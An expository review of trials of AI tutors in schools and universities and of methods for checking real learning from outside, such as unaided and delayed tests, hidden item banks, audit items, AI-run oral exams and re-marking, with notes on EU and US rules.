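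Suppose the twelve-year-old gets ten questions that all ask for a percentage of a number. She can repeat one procedure without deciding whether it applies, so she will probably do well. If half of them asked what percentage one number is of another, she would make more mistakes, but she would practise telling the two types apart, as she must in an exam. A tutor that chooses questions to raise practice scores will choose the ten similar ones. A chatbot can raise her practice scores more directly by giving her the answers.

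### Better practice, no better exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots for practising mathematics, both built on GPT-4, in a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group practised with textbooks and similar resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

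Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base students got 48% higher grades in practice and 17% lower grades on the exam. GPT Tutor students got 127% higher grades in practice and about the same grades on the exam. If the textbook group had averaged 40 out of 100 both times, the averages would have been:

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | about 40 |

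A company that looked only at practice grades would have correctly preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base. But it would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base was better than a textbook and that GPT Tutor more than doubled what students learned.

A similar drop can appear within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited American adults online and gave them 12 fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

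Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could meet that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. An AI tutor makes the same mistake when it treats answers given with help as evidence of skill.

To address this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment, in which they first screened people with unaided questions. Among the 585 who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of 0.20 SD. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. These two kinds of user had similar scores beforehand, but they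 chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison between them isn't randomised. Participants also earned the same whatever they scored, so some of the drop may reflect reduced effort. The test came immediately afterwards, so the drop may not last.

A mastery rule is supposed to stop students from getting by on copied answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. Their program, NUMI, had short videos and practice questions. Some pupils, chosen at random, also got an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Separately, the researchers chose at random which pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, while the others could move on after trying one. About a week later, teachers gave a short test with one question for each type of exercise.

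In the first exercise, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three right in a row by 28.7 percentage points. The rule alone produced no clear gain on the test a week later.

A rule like this would raise the number of streaks even if nobody learned anything, because answering more questions gives pupils more chances of a lucky streak. A pupil with a 50% chance of getting each question right has a 25% chance of getting three in a row in five questions, and a 51% chance in ten. In the trial, the rule made pupils answer 4.6 more questions on average, but they got only 1.2 more right.

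The AI tutor slowed pupils by about 1.6 minutes per question, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise, but no higher on the equivalent question about a topic they hadn't practised. The three-point difference was only marginally significant. If it is real, it is about as large as the benefit of having practised the topic at all, which was also small after a single session.

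### Tutors that students hardly used

The University of Maryland built an AI study assistant and tested it before offering it to all 40,000 students. For autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report that final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor when they compared sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the same-course comparison, students' activity in the university's online learning system was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

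However, Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only 15% of the students in the study used the tutor. If the whole 0.37 SD drop came from those students, each of them would have had to lose about 2.5 SD, which isn't believable. Even if the 15% is a share of all students, with and without access, so that 30% of those with access used the tutor, each user would have had to lose 1.2 SD.

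Therefore, something other than conversations with the tutor probably caused much of the fall. Instructors may have changed their courses when they added the tutor, or students may have relaxed because they knew help was available. With only 15 instructors in each group, the tutor group could also have had stricter markers by chance. Final grades are a poor outcome measure because they depend on who marks them and can include homework that students in either group did with an ordinary chatbot. The university is right to keep withholding the tool, but the trial is weak evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

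*One Click Away*, the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo, measured learning with a better test. It used the MAP mathematics test, which comes from a separate organisation, NWEA, and which the district already gave to every pupil. The trial found a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. The comparison pupils were in other grades at the same schools and had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

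Khanmigo probably contributed little to this gain. According to *One Click Away*, 96% of pupils tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. Pupils wrote to it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain was about what one would expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but pupils' use of it didn't detectably change.

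In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan stresses that his organisation had no part in designing or running the trial. He prefers the paper's estimate of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part actively for a full year. That is a reasonable figure for regular practice on Khan Academy, but it isn't evidence for the AI tutor either.

Young children used another AI program even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of a reading platform in elementary schools. Although schools had set time aside for it, nearly half of the pupils working alone never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When adults sat with pupils to keep them engaged, the pupils used it for one to four minutes more a week, but their achievement didn't improve.

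### Trials in which students came out ahead

The strongest result on an outside measure comes from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Google ran it with the non-profit Fab AI and reported it in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms taught half of their mathematics lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which coaches students with questions. The teachers planned each lesson and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons.

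Pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google hired a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the test. The company scored it without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered material from the trial period, and half covered broader mathematics.

This is good evidence that the whole package worked. It can't show how much the AI contributed, because the Gemini classrooms also had tablets or computers, pair work and a new lesson structure. Google likewise describes the teachers' contribution as essential. Stronger pupils also benefited more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for pupils who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 SD for those who started one below.

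*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test of a closed-loop tutor. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, all students used the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers unless the student had made an effort. Half of the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, the personalised group, a program chose the difficulty of each problem. Among the 770 students analysed, the personalised group scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam. Personalisation raised beginners' scores by 0.22 SD but made almost no difference for students with some Python experience. Students took the exam on paper, in person and without devices. The researchers administered it and hired outside graders to mark it.

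The program estimated each student's mastery partly from a language model's judgements, such as how many serious attempts the student made and how well she used the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and followed the one with the best predicted result. A program like this could raise its own estimate without teaching more, but the course limited its options by requiring every student to complete at least two very hard, two hard and two medium problems in each module. Automatic tests checked whether the students' code worked, and teaching assistants had reviewed the AI-written problems beforehand.

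The trial doesn't show that having an AI tutor is better than having none, because everybody had the chatbot. According to The Hechinger Report, the students were volunteers on an optional course, and the personalised group also practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the others. The paper equates the gain of 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally improve by 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. Beginners on a programming course surely improve much faster, so the gain represents less time.

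Even an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided knowledge test immediately afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. Using AI hardly changed the quality of their essays. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students who had a financial or similar incentive to do well prepared for an exam. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only a textbook.

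Other trials with university students also had conflicting results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), a tutor designed for a Harvard physics course roughly doubled learning gains on an immediate test, even compared with a well-designed class. But in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a tutor for an introductory marketing course made no significant difference.

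### The main trials compared

A positive result means that students with the AI, or with the feature in brackets, did better than the comparison group.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome test | Result | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (GPT Base) | Textbooks | Exam without AI | −17% in grades | No |
| Bastani and colleagues (GPT Tutor) | Textbooks | Exam without AI | About the same | No |
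| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | Same problems, no AI | Researchers' problems, immediately afterwards | −0.20 SD | No |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Other sections of the same course | Final course grades | −0.37 SD (−0.29 SD across all courses) | No |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues (mastery rule) | Same program, no rule | Researchers' test a week later | No clear gain | Yes |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues (AI with the rule) | Same program and rule, no AI | Researchers' test a week later | About +3 percentage points on one practised question | Yes |
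| *One Click Away* | Usual remedial lessons | NWEA's MAP test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | Partly |
| Google | Ordinary lessons | Oxford MeasurEd's test | +0.26 SD | No |
| *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | Course exam, outside graders | +0.15 SD | Yes |
| Contractor and Reyes | No AI | Unaided test, immediately and a week later | +0.27 SD | No |
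| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook only | Exam with an incentive | +0.23 SD | No |

Most of these tutors only helped with work that a teacher or researcher had chosen. The Python tutor was a closed loop, as was NUMI under its mastery rule. Khan Academy was partly closed, because pupils' MAP scores determined where they started and the program tracked their mastery from there.

None of the closed loops produced a clear loss, which is somewhat reassuring about the lesson loop. The trials provide much less evidence about the maker's loop. During the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy was choosing changes to Khanmigo based on whether pupils answered the next question correctly, but the pupils in the trial used Khanmigo too little for their scores to show whether those changes improved the teaching.

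### What separates gains from losses?

The trials differ in age group, subject, country and test all at once, so the table alone isn't enough to answer this question. Trials that randomized a single feature are more useful, but their evidence on guardrails is mixed. In Turkey, replacing answers with hints removed the loss. In Fischer and colleagues' trial, however, students with unrestricted access to the tutor did significantly better than those who could use it only after reading on their own.

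One plausible explanation is that the effect depends on what the AI replaces. The Turkish students and the adults doing fractions were practising the skill the test required, and a chatbot could do that practice for them. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning new facts and ideas, so a chatbot's explanations could add to what they knew. This explanation would also fit the finding that their essays didn't improve. If it is right, a tutor should withhold answers when a student is practising a procedure, but can explain a new topic without first making her struggle through a textbook.

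Teachers may matter more than guardrails. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and 69% of pupils in those classrooms reached the planned 12 hours of use. Tennessee's remedial sessions also had a teacher present, but pupils could choose whether to talk to Khanmigo, and they mostly didn't. Measuring the teachers' contribution would require a trial that gives two groups the same AI and varies only the teacher's role. The trials in *Access is Not Enough* came closest, but the adults in them only encouraged pupils rather than teaching them.

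More use isn't always better. The Python students gained while spending extra time solving problems, whereas the adults who relied on GPT-5 for answers got less practice. Barshay describes a study of 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but this comparison has the same weakness as i-Ready's figures for recommended use.

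The choice of test doesn't explain the pattern either. Tests by outside organisations showed gains in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, while researchers' own tests showed both gains and losses. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined many studies, found no significant difference between types of test. Whether students can use the AI during the test matters much more. In Turkey, students did much better with GPT Base than with a textbook, but only while they could use it.

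## How can real understanding be checked from outside?

An audit needs several kinds of test, because each rules out only one or two ways of scoring well without lasting understanding. A student can pass an unaided exam by memorising steps, or solve an unfamiliar problem today and forget the method by next month.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | Answers that depend on the tutor's help | Memorised steps | A lesson without devices |
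| Delayed test | Gains that fade | Narrow learning | Waiting, and pupils who leave |
| Unfamiliar problems | Memorised steps | Topics nobody tests | Skilled question writing |
| Hidden item bank | Practice on the actual questions | Practice on a predictable style | Writing and guarding the questions |
| Audit items in a familiar test | Gains limited to the usual questions | Tricks the auditor didn't foresee | Space in the test, analysis |
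| Different questions for different pupils | Teaching only what one short test covers | Individual pupils' results | Several versions of the test |
| Oral exam | Answers the pupil can't explain | Knowledge hidden by nerves or language | About half an hour of staff time per pupil |
| Re-marking a random sample | Wrong marks | Poor questions | A few hours of teachers' time |

### Without help, later, and in a new form

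A single test on paper can include the first three checks. Taking away the chatbot exposed the problem with GPT Base in the Turkish trial. A delay matters too, since a week was enough to reverse the result of Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiment. But pupils learn from other lessons during the delay, so a delayed test needs a comparison group that had those same lessons.

An unfamiliar problem tests the same skill but presents it differently. If the tutor always asks for "20% of 50", the test could ask the twelve-year-old to shade 20% of a strip of 50 squares. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites research on the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study, which found that mathematics questions were generally easier when they matched earlier ones in both content and style than when they matched only in content.

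If pupils get 90% on the tutor's questions and 70% on unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar questions may just be harder for everyone. Interpreting the drop requires knowing how pupils who never used the tutor do on both sets.

### Questions the tutor has never seen

With a hidden item bank, someone outside the company writes the test questions and keeps them secret from it. Oxford MeasurEd did something close to this for Google's trial in Sierra Leone. Pupils shouldn't take such a test on the tutor's own platform, because the company would then have all the questions.

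Keeping a test secret hides its exact questions but not their style. A company can still guess most of what is coming from the curriculum and published sample papers. Koretz and Béguin call this predictable repetition the core problem behind score inflation. In one of their examples, a test's straight-line graphs always have a positive slope and a positive intercept, so pupils can learn to handle those graphs and still fail on one that slopes down.

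Their framework treats a test score ζ as a function of a pupil's performance on many small elements, π₁, π₂ and so on. The test weight of element *i* is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

which is how fast the score rises as performance on that element alone improves. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to whatever people conclude from the score. Nobody can calculate inference weights precisely, but comparing the two is still useful. Percentages above 100 may matter a lot to the claim that a pupil knows percentages and yet have a test weight of zero. Skill at eliminating silly options can have a positive test weight and an inference weight of zero. A tutor that maximises the score will teach the second and ignore the first.

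### Planting new items in a familiar test

Researchers have usually detected score inflation with a separate audit test, as they did with NAEP in Kentucky and Texas. Koretz and Béguin point out that a suitable audit test often doesn't exist. NAEP, for instance, covers only three grades and doesn't run every year. Pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences, and schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests.

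One proposal is the self-monitoring assessment, which mixes audit items into the test that counts. Content audit items cover important material that the test normally leaves out. Style audit items cover the usual material but present it differently. To write these items, designers first decide what the score is supposed to mean, then search old exam papers and test-preparation books for repetitions. For an AI tutor, they could instead read a few hundred of its questions. Finding what is missing takes more expertise than finding what is repeated, because the reader has to keep the whole subject in mind.

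Suppose pupils who use a tutor and similar pupils who don't take a test with both kinds of item, with these invented results:

| | Usual items | Audit items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Users | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
| Users' advantage | 25 points | 10 points | 15 points |

The audit items are a little harder for everyone, which explains 8 points of the users' drop. They dropped another 15 points beyond that, so much of their advantage seems to depend on familiar questions. If the users had simply been stronger pupils, they should have led by similar amounts on both kinds of item. This makes the comparison useful even without random assignment, although it becomes unreliable when one group gets nearly everything right.

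If designers include audit items from the first year, before anyone has prepared for the test, they can measure how hard each kind of item normally is. But they have to guess which shortcuts people will find, and the audit items may become familiar too. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several blocks of audit items at the start and using a different one each year.

Designers who wait a few years can see which shortcuts teachers use. But by then, coaching may have made the old questions look easier, including those used to compare one year with the next. If so, the scale has drifted upwards by an unknown amount. The audit can still show which schools have the largest gap between usual and audit items, but it may underestimate overall inflation. To get a clean baseline, the designers can give both kinds of item to pupils somewhere that doesn't use the test. This is hard to arrange between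 states, which have little reason to help each other, but it should be easier for a tutor because plenty of pupils have never used it.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. In many comparisons, the audit items worked as expected. The gap was related to school poverty and to having scored just below the pass mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. But several comparisons found nothing. The method looks promising, but an audit that finds no gap is weak evidence that a score is sound.

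### Different questions for different pupils

Matrix sampling gives each pupil only part of a large set of questions. This avoids the narrow teaching that a short test invites and the lesson time that a long one takes up. The National Academies' *Developing Assessments for the Next Generation Science Standards* (2014) describes it as a method to use when people mainly want results for groups, such as schools or districts. If a district splits 120 questions into six versions of 20 and gives each of its 600 pupils one version, it gets about 100 answers to every question.

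A tutor's maker would then have to prepare pupils for 120 questions instead of 20, which is closer to teaching the subject. But the extra questions don't help much if all 120 have the same predictable style. According to the National Academies, Kentucky's KIRIS used matrix sampling to judge schools, and NAEP results still didn't confirm the early gains on KIRIS. Teachers also can't use the method to see which pupils need help, because two pupils' scores come from different questions.

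### Oral exams, with and without a human examiner

A pupil who has memorised an answer will often struggle with a follow-up question about it. The navy used oral boards to examine the Digital Tutor's graduates for much the same reason. But oral exams take a lot of staff time. Linn (2026) reflects on a heavy schedule of them in *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours.

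AI examiners make oral exams much cheaper. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a spoken final exam for 73 New York University undergraduates in two groups. Students had been handing in good project reports, but many couldn't explain a single decision from their own work when questioned in class. In the exam, an AI voice asked each student about their project and then about a case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 marked the transcript separately, read one another's marks and reasons, and revised their own marks. Claude then set the final grade.

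Marking cost less than a dollar per exam, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the speech. For larger numbers, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate about $3.40 per 30-minute exam. That comes to $3,400 for 1,000 students, compared with roughly $25,000 for two human graders. Writing a new exam took them four to eight hours.

The accuracy of the grades is less clear. In the first group, the three models initially agreed exactly on 29% of the rubric scores, and Gemini's average total was 3.3 points higher than Claude's, out of 20. After reading one another's marks, they agreed on 74%. Some of that increase may come from good arguments and some from models copying each other. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but after reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of the lower scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that this was an informal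 comparison and that they still need experts to re-mark exams blind.

The exam served as an outside check and revealed a gap in the teaching. Students in the first group averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, a topic that had received too little class time. The instructors spent more time on it, and the next group averaged 2.70. The two groups had different students, so the improvement may have other causes.

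Some of the faults would have been easy to miss. The AI examiner was told to choose one of eight cases at random, but in the first week it chose the same case in six of seven exams, so students could have told their friends what to expect. For the second group, ordinary code chose the case, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams. NYU Stern now offers the system to instructors elsewhere, with the topics fixed before the conversation starts.

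Challen and Zilles built a typed interview for a small course on AI at the University of Illinois. One model interviewed the student, while a second, hidden model followed the rubric and directed the questions. The median cost was $0.27. Before using the system, they tested it on 11 simulated students, including one who confidently invented facts and one who tried to manipulate the grading. The topic was a fictional scientific procedure, so the language models playing ignorant students couldn't draw on real knowledge. All 11 got the intended grade, and the system passed all 619 automated checks.

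The system then graded real students too generously. It gave the top grade in 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model that re-marked the finished transcripts gave it in two. The live marker was giving full credit for points that students made only after leading questions. None of the 11 simulated students had needed prompting in this way. When the researchers added one who knew all the material but volunteered none of it, the system gave it the top grade as well. A tutor tested only on simulated students could easily have a similar undetected flaw.

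The best evidence that an AI examiner can measure something the written work doesn't show comes from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), an AI system questioned students about programs they had submitted, at an average model cost of at most $1.37 per sitting. Oral exam scores had essentially no correlation with code quality (−0.07) but did correlate with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). This is consistent with the idea that good code is no longer strong evidence that a student understands it. However, average grades also reflect confidence and command of the language, which help in any oral exam.

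Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that marking fluency in oral exams will penalise students who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may reward students for speaking well without teaching them how. One of the New York students wrote that the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure. In the second group, 63% of those surveyed found the exam more stressful than a written one, though 66% agreed that it tested their actual understanding. A typed exam helps students who stammer, but not those who are slow to write in a second language. An oral exam is probably best used to check a sample of pupils, where a bad day can't lower anyone's grade.

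### Re-marking a random sample

If a share *p* of the tutor's marks are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of the tutor's marks are wrong, a teacher who checks 59 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 2% are wrong, the teacher needs to check 149. At a minute each, the smaller sample takes about an hour. Estimating the error rate takes more answers. If a teacher re-marks 200 and disagrees with 10% of the marks, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 6% and 14%.

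The sample has to be random and include answers that the tutor marked right, because pupils have little reason to complain about a mark that is too high. No student asked Challen and Zilles for a re-grade, although that may also be because the grades didn't count. Checking only the answers on which several models disagree would miss any that all the models marked wrongly in the same way. At New York University, which used three models, that rule selected one exam out of 37 in the second group.

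The teacher should also mark without seeing the tutor's mark, to avoid being influenced by it. One teacher's mark can still be wrong, so a second teacher should mark some of the sample. When Challen and Zilles each re-marked the same ten transcripts, they agreed exactly on six and were two grades apart on one.

Re-marking answers can't reveal that a question was trivial if the tutor marked it correctly, so the teachers should also read the questions and some of the lessons. Educators who read lesson plans without knowing their scores caught a decline that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's index had scored as an improvement.

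### Is a second AI from another maker an outside check?

Having another company's model grade the tutor's tests is not enough by itself to check real understanding, because the questions still come from the tutor and the two models may make the same mistakes.

Challen and Zilles's re-marking shows that changing the marking procedure can affect grades more than switching to another company's model. GPT-5.2 marked live, updating its grades after every message. Claude Fable 5 then re-marked the work by reading the whole transcript at once, and matched only 35% of the live grades. When GPT-5.2 re-marked the whole transcripts, it also matched only about a third of its own live grades, and its new grades matched Claude's 65% of the time.

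A second model is therefore useful for a cheap second reading, especially of the finished conversation. It becomes part of an outside measure when people with no stake in the tutor choose the questions, write the marking instructions and check a sample of the marks. The tutor's maker also shouldn't choose the model, since it could try several and keep the one that gives the tutor the best results.

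### How an outside test wears out

An outside test stays informative only while nobody uses its scores to choose between versions of a tutor. Suppose the test covers 40 of the 200 skills in a curriculum, and pupils score 50% on every skill. The company tries many versions of its tutor and keeps the one with the best test scores, which raises the 40 tested skills to 70% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average test score rises by 20 points, but the average across the whole curriculum rises by only four.

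This can happen even if nobody cheats or sees the questions, because choosing versions by their scores favours those that happen to teach the 40 tested skills. Luck adds to the problem, just as it made the forecast for the best-looking teaching policy too high. Testing more pupils reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove the advantage of having taught the tested skills.

Replacing questions limits the damage and reveals it. If the examiners swap half of the 40 skills for others from the curriculum, pupils will score 70% on the old half and 50% on the new half. A self-monitoring assessment measures this same difference. Koretz and Béguin also suggest giving new audit items to only some pupils at first, so that the items are still new to most pupils the following year.

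Limiting feedback slows the process because the company has less information to select on. The examiners could report one overall result a year and count a change as an improvement only when it is larger than chance would explain. They could also save some questions to use only once, at the end.

Keeping test questions secret conflicts with releasing the results for each question. An auditor needs those results because a single question can account for much of an effect, but Gilbert and Soland note that trials seldom publish them. The simplest compromise is to give the auditor everything immediately and publish each question's results once it is no longer in use.

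### A worked audit

A company reports that its tutor raises scores by 0.60 SD on its own test. A district runs a trial with an outside test and finds a gain of 0.15 SD, so a quarter of the gain carries over. This would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th, rather than to the 73rd as the company's figure implies.

The district has to decide beforehand how many pupils to test. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, the usual formula for each group is

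$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}\,(1 - r^2)$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The last term reduces the required sample size to account for a pretest, where *r* is the correlation between the pretest and the final test.

| How the district assigns pupils | Pretest | Pupils in each group |
|---|---|---|
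| Individually | None | About 700 |
| Individually | Correlation of 0.7 | About 355 |
| In whole classes of 25 | None | About 2,400 |

Classmates share a teacher, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The last row assumes that a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes. A pretest would reduce that figure too.

Even with 355 pupils per group, if the trial finds 0.15 SD, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.26 SD, or about 7% to 43% of the company's gain. The district can say with some confidence that the company's test exaggerated the benefit, but not exactly by how much. Halving the range would take four times as many pupils.

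The missing 0.45 SD isn't all score inflation. Forgetting and a narrow outside test can shrink an effect too, and so can an unreliable test, because random error spreads the scores out. To find the causes, the district could give both groups several short tests. These results are invented:

| Test | Effect |
|---|---|
| Company's test, immediately | 0.60 SD |
| Similar questions, four weeks later | 0.45 SD |
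| Same skills in an unfamiliar form, four weeks later | 0.25 SD |
| Outside test of the year's curriculum, four weeks later | 0.15 SD |

Here, forgetting would explain 0.15 SD of the loss, dependence on familiar questions 0.20 SD, and narrow coverage 0.10 SD. The company could respond with more review, more varied practice and a wider range of lessons, respectively. The differences between rows are also uncertain, so only a large difference should change anyone's plans.

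A district that gets this result doesn't necessarily have to drop the tutor. An effect of 0.15 SD is respectable for school software if the price is low, but it doesn't justify a price based on an effect of 0.60 SD.

### Three objections

Extra testing takes a little time from learning. Three 20-minute tests a year take an hour, while a pupil who uses a tutor for half an hour a week spends 18 hours on it over a 36-week school year. Taking the tests also helps pupils remember the material, and a school could make up the hour by dropping an hour of the tutor's own quizzes.

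A stronger objection is that outside tests can be narrow too, which is why Kulik and Fletcher recommended using both local and standardised tests. The maker should be free to name skills that the outside test leaves out, as long as somebody else writes the questions on those skills. It shouldn't decide which test was fair after seeing the results.

Small schools can't run a trial alone that detects a difference of 0.15 SD, but ten schools with 71 pupils each could run one together if they assign pupils individually and use a good pretest. A teacher can still check one class for bigger problems. If 30 pupils each answer five questions in the tutor's style and five in a new style, the teacher has a good chance of detecting a gap of about 15 percentage points. She would need results from pupils who haven't used the tutor to know how much of that gap is normal.

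### A minimum scheme

A teacher can first test the tutor's estimates. If the tutor says that 25 pupils have mastered percentages, nearly all of them should be able to answer a simple percentage question on paper two weeks later, with devices away. If only 15 can, the tutor's estimate is wrong for this class, whatever the reason. Once a term, the teacher should give a few questions like this, at least one of them in an unfamiliar form, and re-mark about 60 randomly chosen answers. She should also ask a few randomly chosen pupils to explain an answer aloud. International Education News' *Be Honest, Grow With Your Students* (2026) includes an interview with Roselyn Baronia, who added an oral defence of this kind to a coding assignment in her high-school computer science course.

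A district should choose a test that the tutor's maker neither supplies nor sees, and give different pupils different parts of it. If the district can't provide the tutor to every school at once, it can draw lots to decide which schools start first and use the others as a comparison group. The results should include every pupil assigned to the tutor, because counting only those who use it as directed repeats the problem with i-Ready's figures. The contract should let the maker see the overall results but not the questions, and the district should replace some of the questions every year.

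A developer can keep using in-system measures to choose the next exercise. To decide which version of the product to keep, it should pay an independent group at least once a year to test real students after a delay and without help. It should announce the main outcome measure before the trial starts, then publish the effect on its own test beside the effect on the outside test, even when the outside effect is much smaller. If its own measure rises over two rounds of changes but the outside result doesn't, it should stop using that measure to choose between versions.

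## Who is obliged to check?

As of December 2026, no general rule in the EU, the United States or England requires the maker of an AI tutor to show that students learn from it, as measured by a test someone else wrote. The strictest rule about outside tests comes from an American service that reviews research, and it affects only the studies that service reviews. The EU's rules are legally binding, but they mostly require documents and human oversight, and they don't apply until December 2027.

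| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it require evidence of learning from an outside measure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and schools, from December 2027 | No. It requires documents, logs, oversight and an accuracy figure |
| What Works Clearinghouse standards | Researchers who want a good rating | Yes, for main findings in mathematics and most of reading |
| US evidence tiers | Schools and districts spending certain federal money | Partly. The top three tiers need a study, but the law doesn't specify who writes the test |
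| English product standards | Suppliers, as guidance | No. They cover safety and design |
| English exam regulation | Exam boards | Yes, for pupils' grades, but it doesn't evaluate tutors |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies its heavier duties to a list of high-risk uses, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the current text. The list covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, colleges and vocational training, including when the outcomes are "used to steer the learning process", a description that closely fits a closed-loop tutor.

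A maker can avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The maker judges this itself, records its reasons and registers the system. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and a tutor's estimate of a student's mastery seems to fit. The European Commission reasons the same way about a different kind of system, software that assigns children to schools.

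It is harder to tell whether the list covers a general chatbot that a student uses at home. The list covers education in institutions, and a system's intended purpose depends on what its maker writes in the instructions and advertising. AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) criticised undefined terms and uncertain scope, concentrating on the education entries.

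Under the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s. Before release, the maker must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has fixed in advance. The Act doesn't list poor learning as a risk, though a lawyer could argue that a tutor that wastes a year of a child's time damages her right to education.

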